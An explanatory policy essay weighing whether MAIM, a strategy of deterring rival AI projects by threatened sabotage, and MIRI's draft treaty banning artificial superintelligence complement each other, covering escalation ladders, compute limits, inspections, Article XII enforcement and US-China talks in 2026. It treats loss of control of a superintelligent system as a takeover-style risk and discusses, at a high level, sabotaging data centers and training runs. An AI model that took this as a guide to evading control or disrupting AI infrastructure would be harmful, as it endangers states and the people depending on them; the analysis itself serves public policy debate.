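# Arguments that MAIM deterrence and a verified superintelligence treaty are complementary

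## Deterrence by sabotage, a superintelligence treaty, and what it means to combine them

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for how rival states might keep one another from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that sought dominance through AI. Other writers want an international treaty instead, in which states agree not to build ASI and verify one another's compliance. Some writers argue that the two plans need each other, even though MAIM relies on threats and a treaty on consent. In their view, threats would bring states to negotiate, a treaty needs force behind it, and inspections would make the threats less dangerous.

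### How MAIM is supposed to work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper of March 2025. They argue that if a rival came close to ASI, a government would have reason to stop the project early whether it expected the rival to keep control of the system or lose it, and so would not need to work out which was likelier. A rival that kept control would command a workforce of superhuman scientists and engineers, who might develop weapons that nobody else could answer, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear deterrence. If the rival lost control, the system would threaten everyone, including the rival's own allies. Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later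 defense of the proposal, give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American promise to use ASI only for peaceful purposes.

All of this assumes that a lead in AI can turn into dominance, and critics have objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that months could be enough if one side reached an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research and development that is fully autonomous rather than AI-assisted. A recursion is also the main red line they propose, so a rival that detected one would respond. Their reply does not establish that a recursion would work, but the case for deterrence largely doesn't depend on this, because a government that merely thinks it might work has a motive for sabotage.

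Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage (such as spoiling a training run), open cyberattacks on data centers, and physical strikes on the hardware. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also counts energy infrastructure among the targets. The top rung is hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. An act that disables or delays a rival's AI project is called a "maiming attack". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI development, says in its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets an attacker find out whether milder measures suffice.

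Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is currently feasible because frontier data centers are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. They also expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. To make these threats more orderly, they recommend that states make their escalation ladders known, tie sabotage to concrete security interests, keep talking about where the red lines are, avoid hardening their projects in ways that a rival would read as a drastic escalation, and adopt shared transparency and verification. MAIM is therefore partly a forecast and partly a policy, and the two are easy to confuse. The barest version needs no treaty, but the more stable versions, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe them, include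 verification and enforcement.

### Denial, punishment and preemption

Deterrence theory distinguishes denial from punishment. Denial makes an act likely to fail, for example by arming an ally against invasion. Punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure, such as sanctions. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) describes denial as disrupting an aggressor's military forces, which raises the chance of defeating the aggression, and punishment as damaging things that civilians value, which increases the harm the aggressor suffers for it.

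A rough calculation shows why the difference between denial and punishment matters. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain from ASI, *p* the chance that its project succeeds, *c* the cost of the project and *k* the harm that others would inflict in response. A state that weighs only expected value goes ahead when *pG* − *c* − *k* > 0. Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *k*. If the state values ASI at a hundred times the cost of the project, denial alone must push the chance of success below one percent to deter it.

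Most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder work by denial, meaning they prevent a rival's project from succeeding. MIRI's essay questions whether sabotage can do this well enough. Developers watch training closely and can restart from the last good version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have. In tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects. The essay acknowledges that this is a small sample of games, and that cautious leaders might give up a project that will probably fail even when the expected value favors trying. Still, if sabotage only delays projects, deterrence has to rely on the top steps of the ladder, which threaten punishment and carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

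Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing ASI. A state that hardens its project against attack spends resources it could have put into research, and it reveals its intentions if it ignores repeated warnings. This seems right, but it is a more modest defense of MAIM than claiming it would prevent ASI. Slowing and exposing a rival has some value to a government that wants to preserve a balance of power. For anyone who thinks a single ASI could kill everybody, delay is only useful if something else happens in the meantime.

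The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back with devastating effect. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, attributes MAD's success partly to its clear red line, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who hold MAIM to MAD's standards have misread it, because MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation after an attack. They liken this preemption to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Preemption doesn't require an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and it can stop a project even if no one knows who carried it out.

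They are right about attribution, which matters after sabotage, but the harder problem comes before it. A retaliating state knows what it is responding to, whereas a state that preempts has to judge an unfinished project from outside. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that for deterrence to work, states must be able to both see what a rival is doing and sabotage it consistently faster than the rival can reach a decisive advantage. The response window is the time in which a state can still answer a breakout (a secret or open advance beyond agreed limits), and much of the case for adding inspection to deterrence depends on how long it is. Hardening projects against sabotage leaves a state fewer options in that window. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles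 would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

### The treaty draft

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every other state. Members would not develop ASI or allow anyone in their territory to do so. They would also give up activities that materially advance toward ASI, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

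The main limits apply to training, the computation that sets an AI model's internal parameters. The draft measures this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second.

| Computation used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
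| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce limits on computation. The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, one unit being the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100 processor, about 989 trillion operations per second at a standard precision. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The threshold also fits the training limits, because a prohibited run on undeclared chips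 would be possible but very slow. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Those calculations hold only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to escape all monitoring would match the capability of runs prohibited today. They therefore propose restricting research too, which they acknowledge is controversial and normally a bad idea. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

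An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, monitor their use and classify research, and each Council member could veto its decisions. Both governments would also verify compliance themselves, because neither would trust the other or an international staff to do it. If a state broke the rules, others could respond first with diplomacy and sanctions and finally with "Protective Actions", which cover cyber sabotage and military strikes.

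Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The halt might last decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse.

### Three meanings of "complementary"

Two policies can complement each other in different ways, and evidence for one way does little to support the others. One policy may lead to the other over time. The negotiation claim is that deterrence leads to a treaty in this way, because states that can sabotage each other's projects come to prefer an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation. The treaty's drafters sketch a different illustrative path, which begins with joint declarations and exchanges of information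 between Washington and Beijing and does not involve threats of sabotage.

Alternatively, one policy may be part of the other. Under the enforcement claim, a treaty against ASI contains a deterrent, because the parties must expect a violation to fail or to leave the violator worse off. On this reading, the treaty keeps the threat of sabotage and sets rules for it.

The verification claim is that inspections and the threat of sabotage each work better with the other. Inspections can assure a state that its rival is not close to ASI, so it has less reason to strike on a guess, and the threat of sabotage gives the rival a reason to admit inspectors. This argument may be circular. MIRI's essay observes that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line the state cannot monitor, if it is relying on that same threat to obtain the monitoring. Some of the complementarity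 also comes from the definitions. If "MAIM" already includes verification, the two are trivially complementary. The claims are informative only if they are about combining the threat of sabotage alone with a negotiated agreement.

The two could also be substitutes. If threats alone kept every state well short of ASI, a treaty would add inspectors and research bans for little benefit. If inspection made cheating impossible and no state wished to leave the treaty, standing plans for sabotage would add only the danger of using them by mistake. Barnett and Scher treat the two as separate scenarios, with sabotage producing a halt "through threats" rather than cooperation. They rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium under sabotage, and both as low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgments, and they reject the sabotage strategy as reckless.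 But they also think that getting enough visibility and capacity for sabotage may require so much coordination that the regime would resemble the global "off switch" they favor.

Deterrence could also make a treaty harder to verify, even while making it more attractive. A government that expects sabotage has reason to disperse its chips, harden its data centers and build new ones in secret. Scher and colleagues believe that large secret state facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, but warn that such facilities could undermine the agreement if they appeared. A few years of mutual sabotage might well lead states to build them.

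### Where each plan would stop AI

MAIM and the treaty draft also differ in what they are meant to prevent. MAIM targets bids for dominance. It lets states and companies keep building more capable models, short of an intelligence recursion or something comparably threatening, although *Against racing to AGI* predicts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. The treaty would stop general AI progress immediately, before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. Its training ban starts below the compute already used for some models when MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit.

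If a company trains a new general-purpose model with 10²⁵ FLOP while human researchers direct the work, it has not begun a recursion, so MAIM's main red line gives its rivals no cause to act. The same training run exceeds the treaty's limit tenfold, and the draft treaty presumes that unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at ASI, whatever the company says it intended. The treaty's line is easier to observe because it does not depend on judging intentions, but it also forbids much work that would probably be harmless.

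The means of enforcement do not settle where to draw the red line. MIRI's essay would keep deterrence but move the line earlier, to chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in data centers, to forestall advanced AI altogether, though this would delay some of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that better transparency could let states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. But they present MAIM as something to maintain for "some years" until states can move to a more verifiably stable form of deterrence, and they do not commit to a general halt. Two governments that negotiated under threat of sabotage might agree to ban recursion, verify the ban and continue developing AI without crossing that line. Hendrycks and Khoja could count that as a success, but the treaty's drafters would think it left most of the danger in place.

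## Whether the threat of sabotage brings states to negotiate

Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to resist inspections until they have a pressing reason to accept them. States will not "rush to implement verification mechanisms without a strong cause", they write, and a standoff in which each side can wreck the other's AI projects would supply the cause. Their essay does not number its premises, but the negotiation claim seems to need three:

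1. Each side can seriously disrupt the other's AI projects.
2. Each side knows this, and knows that the other has a motive to do it.
3. Both would be worse off in an unstructured standoff, guessing at what the other is building and what might provoke an attack, than in one with understood red lines and inspections.

Both sides should therefore accept transparency that they would otherwise refuse.

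Hendrycks and Khoja support the first premise with their points about large data centers and lax security, and they add that fixing these weaknesses would take enough time and effort to make a developer less competitive. On the second, they say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to AI's importance as American ones. On the third, they argue that rational states without cooperative measures will escalate, perhaps too early or by mistake. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

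The essay expresses hope that a more verifiable regime will replace MAIM after some years. In that regime, data center inspections and checks on chip locations would supplement espionage and sabotage. A treaty banning ASI could be part of the regime, but the essay doesn't say that it must be.

### From a costly race to an agreement

The payoff tables in *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, help show what the threat of sabotage could change. The first row below shows the contest as advocates of racing see it, and the second as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

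| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In the first row, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second row, a state does better by holding back if its rival holds back (5 beats 3) and by racing if its rival races (1 beats 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone partly because a state that others can sabotage is less likely to build a commanding lead. If they are right, the threat of sabotage makes an agreement more attractive by reducing what a state could gain without one.

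But a state also needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. If the probability of that is *q*, then with the numbers in the second row, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so the state should hold back only if *q* is above one third. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but any payoffs in the same order produce one. A state may be able to wreck its rival's project without knowing whether the rival is keeping its word, which is why inspections would be worth having.

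Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation critique, that a state which halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails. This objection is strongest against a demand for a general halt. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie threats of sabotage to especially risky work such as an intelligence recursion, and a state that gave up recursion would keep the rest of its program. A treaty can also offer a state its rival's commitment to stop, which an attack cannot. Without that offer, the threat of sabotage looks better suited to winning a ban on recursion than a ban on training large models.

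### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate divides the case for MAIM into three steps and gives each a rough probability. He treats the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, although he thinks the logic applies to any pair of rivals.

He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI, meaning either the end of Communist Party rule or the end of China as a great power. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60 percent chance that it will sabotage American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If both happen, he gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

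Delaney describes this 25 percent as the chance that sabotage dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But by his own definitions, the first two steps, at 42 percent, already include that delay, and the third adds that the United States gives way. Neither number is the chance of a treaty, because the United States could give way by quietly dropping a project without signing anything or admitting inspectors. The estimate also leaves out some outcomes that MAIM's supporters would call successes. Delaney notes that the United States might not race at all, at least visibly, if it expected sabotage to work. That outcome would fail his second step because no attack would occur.

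His third step matters most for negotiation. He argues that the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and that the United States could achieve most of its aims while China also remained powerful. Both sides would then gain a lot from a bargain. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a wider war.

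Delaney also explains why a state that sabotages a rival might accept limits on itself. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. And if China feared ASI enough to take the risks of sabotage, it would probably also give up some of its own AI development in return for an American slowdown. This is more plausible for China, which has a large AI industry to bargain with, than for Russia. Delaney says Russia may have more reason to resort to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete. But Russia has little frontier development to give up, so Washington would gain little from a promise of Russian restraint.

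Domestic politics is also an obstacle. In their joint critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians could portray a settlement under threat as giving in to blackmail, which might prevent a deal even if it was in the country's interest. In his later review, Delaney suggests that the United States could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. That explanation would be easier to give under a mutual treaty than after a one-sided retreat.

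### Using threats to get inspectors in

David Abecassis argues in MIRI's essay that threatening a rival into accepting inspections is circular if only those inspections could show when to carry out the threat. He sees one way out: threatening assets that have no clear link to dangerous AI, inside or outside the AI industry, which a state can do without knowing what its rival is training. He calls this approach apparently unprecedented and a form of blackmail that states have reason to resist, and he thinks any transparency gained this way would need very close scrutiny.

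Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can begin with the capabilities states already have, because spies can get into AI companies and red lines can be vague at first. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. Delaney similarly points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. Over time, governments could clarify their red lines through talks or, if talks failed, through early and limited sabotage.

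This reply breaks the logical circle. States often act on poor information, and a rival that knows this may prefer to provide better information. Refusing inspections is also much easier to observe than starting a recursion, so a state could make refusal itself the trigger for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to proposing this when they say that a state which hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency confirms its hostile intentions.

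It is harder to see why the rival would believe such a threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". Turning away inspectors would often look harmless. A nuclear warning could also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite one similar to the earlier example, in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason why China might not dare to attack American AI projects, even by cyberattack.

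Espionage may also reveal less than the reply assumes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defense of MAIM, but it doesn't make a threat based on guesswork more persuasive. Abecassis thinks a recursion could happen too fast for rivals to respond, perhaps taking only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Only the slower estimate leaves time to negotiate after a recursion has begun.

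Espionage and vague red lines are probably enough to get governments to discuss inspections, because covert sabotage is a credible threat even between nuclear powers. They do much less to support a demand that a rival open its most secret facilities.

### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would drop the threats altogether. He repeats several objections from the RAND critique, which he co-wrote. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that a state that reached ASI before the attack came could block it. According to the critique, each side would also watch the other so anxiously that the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr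 approvingly quotes ChatGPT's summary of his views, according to which strategies built on threats risk encouraging secrecy and arms racing. If so, MAIM would make governments less willing to admit inspectors.

His alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", has four elements:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. The United States would make this official doctrine, be open about its posture, and avoid using AI in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. The two governments could also work together on shared fears, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
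- The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and build systems to detect misuse and loss of control.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- It would make its AI infrastructure and its wider society resilient, which Mazarr considers the most important element. Measures include concealing, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, as well as better cybersecurity and preparation for disasters.

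Mazarr regards the ability to retaliate as the true source of peace between the nuclear superpowers. He thinks MAIM reverses this logic because it depends on a standing threat to strike first.

Mazarr's argument depends on his forecast that ASI will arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one country could seize control. He also observes that neither American nor Chinese leaders seem to expect such a moment. If he is right, the second premise of the negotiation claim is doubtful, because states that don't fear sudden defeat have little reason to sabotage rivals or to bargain to avoid being sabotaged. If a recursion can produce a sudden lead, his plan has to rely heavily on promises.

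*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest note that a promise made today has to bind a government that may later be far more powerful, and that its leaders and their aims may change. They conclude that such a promise is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and easier if its adversaries are unsure. Mazarr's assurances would therefore work best if AI develops gradually, as he expects.

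His plan does not restrict AI development, so it is an alternative to an ASI treaty as well as to MAIM. The same is true of a similar RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It calls for making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

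### Should data centers be easy to attack?

MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium imply opposite policies for data centers. MAIM requires them to stay vulnerable. According to Delaney, a government that prefers MAIM to racing should put data centers in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to start a war, and stop short of the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside and cyberattacks still work. Mazarr would make data centers harder to destroy, because a state that can't destroy its rival's AI infrastructure has less reason to try.

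A company may be able to compromise by keeping criminals out while remaining exposed to a major power's best hackers, or to a missile. But if China can sabotage a data center, it can probably also steal from it, and neither the company nor its government seems likely to accept that for long without getting something in return.

Hiding and dispersing chips would also make a treaty harder to verify. Mazarr's plan has a similar problem, because if China followed the same advice, the United States would find it harder to get the intelligence that the plan's second element requires.

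### How long the threat would last

The threat of sabotage may weaken even without deliberate hardening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI progress depends partly on improvements in algorithms and chips, which a rival can't stop by destroying a data center. If these improve enough and training is spread over many sites, developers could eventually advance AI without large data centers. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but is unlikely to halt it permanently.

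If better defenses left missiles as the only threat before then, the standoff could go wrong as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. A state might wrongly believe that its opponent was training its most advanced system in a particular data center, and consider firing on it to keep its threat credible. Delaney notes that if China fired its long-range missiles, the United States apparently couldn't know that the strike was non-nuclear. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that direct military conflict between the two countries would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, let alone talks on mutual verification. A missile strike could therefore destroy the negotiations that the lower steps of the escalation ladder were meant to encourage.

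A government that wants to trade its ability to sabotage a rival for an agreement should do so while it still has that ability. But the rival may also see that ability declining and have reason to stall.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think that deterrence and cooperation might complement each other. Deterrence could provide more years in which to make AI safe, and cooperation could produce more progress in each year. If total progress is roughly the number of years multiplied by the progress per year, each makes the other more valuable. But doubling the time achieves nothing if hostility halves the yearly progress. They consider cooperation worth pursuing in any case and remain undecided about deterrence. Unlike the claim that the threat of sabotage brings states to negotiate, their argument does not require threats to cause the cooperation.

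Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would launch preventive attacks, because policymakers who have never dealt with ASI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That dismissal lowers the risk of war, but it would also make threats of sabotage less influential, since neither side would take the underlying danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues concede that a visible intelligence explosion could change this and make a government willing to risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

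They also doubt treaties, because verification may not work, states may refuse the monitoring it requires, and better algorithms may one day let people build ASI on widely available hardware. They are more hopeful about sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of ASI, so states have reason to share this research without being threatened. Sharing research is also a much smaller commitment than a treaty to stop building ASI.

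### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China resumed discussions about AI in 2026, providing a limited test of whether the threat of sabotage brings states to negotiate. During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and President Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this step as a promised end to a two-year freeze. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said that shared alarm over Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, had prompted the preparatory discussions. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower purpose, which was to develop best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors.

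In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), so the name does not necessarily mean that the talks are about ASI. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

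Bessent described the plans again on November 10, before a third meeting between the presidents in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and set up the alert channel. Bessent also hoped it would prevent misunderstandings between them. The plans are close to what MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which was a modest exchange of technical practices rather than an arms-control deal.

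None of these stated motives is a fear that the other side will sabotage AI projects. Sabotage could still have played some part, since governments may not admit to such a fear, and an alert channel would be useful to a state worried that its rival might mistake an accident for an attack. But the talks are evidence against the strongest version of the negotiation claim, that rivals will not cooperate on AI until threats force them to. Alarm at a new model seems to have been enough to start the talks. It may not be enough to bring about inspections, since the announced aims include neither inspections nor any limit on how capable either country's AI may become.

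## Whether a treaty needs force behind it

The enforcement claim is that a treaty needs a deterrent because inspectors can find a hidden data center but cannot close one that a government has decided to defend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. A state might expel the inspectors and train whatever AI systems it liked, or it might never join the treaty.

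### From an airstrike proposal to a treaty article

In a March 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

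In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky denied that he was proposing nuclear strikes. He meant that members should accept the risk of a nuclear-armed country retaliating for a conventional strike. He argued that they should announce this in advance because a clear warning might prevent a war. Without one, Russia might refuse to join and start building a cluster, confident that its nuclear threats would protect it, while the members were determined to destroy the cluster anyway. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that attacking a non-member would be extraordinary.

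His later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* refers readers to MIRI's draft treaty and describes the force behind it as "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Article XII of the draft sets out when members may use that force. Scher and colleagues say similar agreements often leave this implicit, but they spelled it out because "this deterrence regime is core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and because a written article can also limit abuse.

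### What the draft permits

Under Article XII, a party may take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is pursuing ASI in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. The target doesn't have to be a party to the treaty. The article cites the right of self-defense in the United Nations Charter, interpreted as covering preemptive action. Any action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, milder measures should come first, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, a party may sabotage AI development by cyberattack, seize chips, or use military force against AI hardware and the facilities that directly support it.

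The draft treaty also contains rules meant to keep an attack from growing into a wider war. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or the attacker itself decides that the threat is over. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or respond with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards and can penalize one that was unnecessary or disproportionate.

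The promise not to retaliate is probably the weakest of these rules. It does not bind countries that never joined, and a member that has just lost a data center could insist that the attack was not "measured", which would release it from the promise.

Leaving the treaty does not free a state from the ban on ASI. Article XV lets a party withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them to a Council-approved location abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, requires only 90 days' notice. After withdrawing, the state remains a possible target of Protective Actions, like any other non-member. But a state willing to defy the ban may also ignore the terms of exit.

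### One superpower suspects the other

Suppose American intelligence finds signs that China is running an undeclared cluster of AI chips. (The procedure would be the same if China suspected the United States.) Articles X and XI provide for these steps:

1. Washington notifies Beijing, the Executive Council and the head of the Coalition Technical Body. Beijing has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and 5 days to explain.
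2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, Washington can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to the suspected site.
3. If the Council agrees, China must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make China give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

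If China used all the time allowed, this would take at least six days, plus however long the Council deliberated. The drafters estimate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach the treaty's training limit. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need about twelve days and 10,000 chips little more than one, so the inspectors might arrive after the run had finished. Other countries could still respond, because a run that crosses the limit is probably far from producing ASI.

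A bigger problem is that the Council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so China could block the inspection of its own site. It could also reject individual inspectors, since both the accuser and the accused must approve the team. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modeled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote.

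The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but does not define "proactive". A formal finding that China had violated the treaty would presumably count, so China could probably block it.

Protective Actions, however, do not require a vote. If the United States believed it had credible evidence, it could act alone and could then probably veto any finding that its attack was unjustified.

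The legal case for attacking might still be doubtful. Running an undeclared cluster breaks the treaty's rules on chips, but Article XII also requires that the activity be aimed at ASI. The draft presumes this aim only for unauthorized AI development that exceeds the training limits. China might claim that it was using the chips to run existing models for its army. An inspection would be the surest way to check, but China had blocked it.

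The treaty's text seems to imply that its two leading members would fall back on something close to MAIM in a serious dispute, although the drafters do not describe it this way. Each government would judge the other's project from outside and decide alone whether to attack it. Scher and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that no agreement can prevent a party from taking action it considers necessary for its security. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling.

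Even so, the two governments would know more than they would under MAIM alone. They would have years of data from monitored facilities, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both. The draft also forbids deliberate concealment from satellites and other remote surveillance, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious. The treaty would work better against a third country, because Washington and Beijing could approve an inspection together, cut off the supply of chips and share the burden of enforcement.

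### How Article XII compares with MAIM

| | MAIM | Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A destabilizing AI project, above all an intelligence recursion | Credible evidence of work aimed at ASI that breaches limits on chips, training or research |
| Who decides | Each state alone | Each party alone, although the Council may recommend action |
| Limits | An escalation ladder that ends with attacks on assets unrelated to AI | Milder measures first except in emergencies, only force that prevents ASI, and set conditions for stopping |
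| Review | None | By the Council afterwards, probably subject to veto |
| Retaliation | No promise against it | Parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions |

MAIM and Article XII of the treaty rely on much the same means of attack. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) showed MAIM's escalation ladder as an example of how to disrupt a violator's AI development. The main differences are that Article XII applies much earlier in AI development and gives the target a published way to end the attack. MAIM includes no promise against retaliation, but its target may still be isolated, since Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to alarm even the state's own allies.

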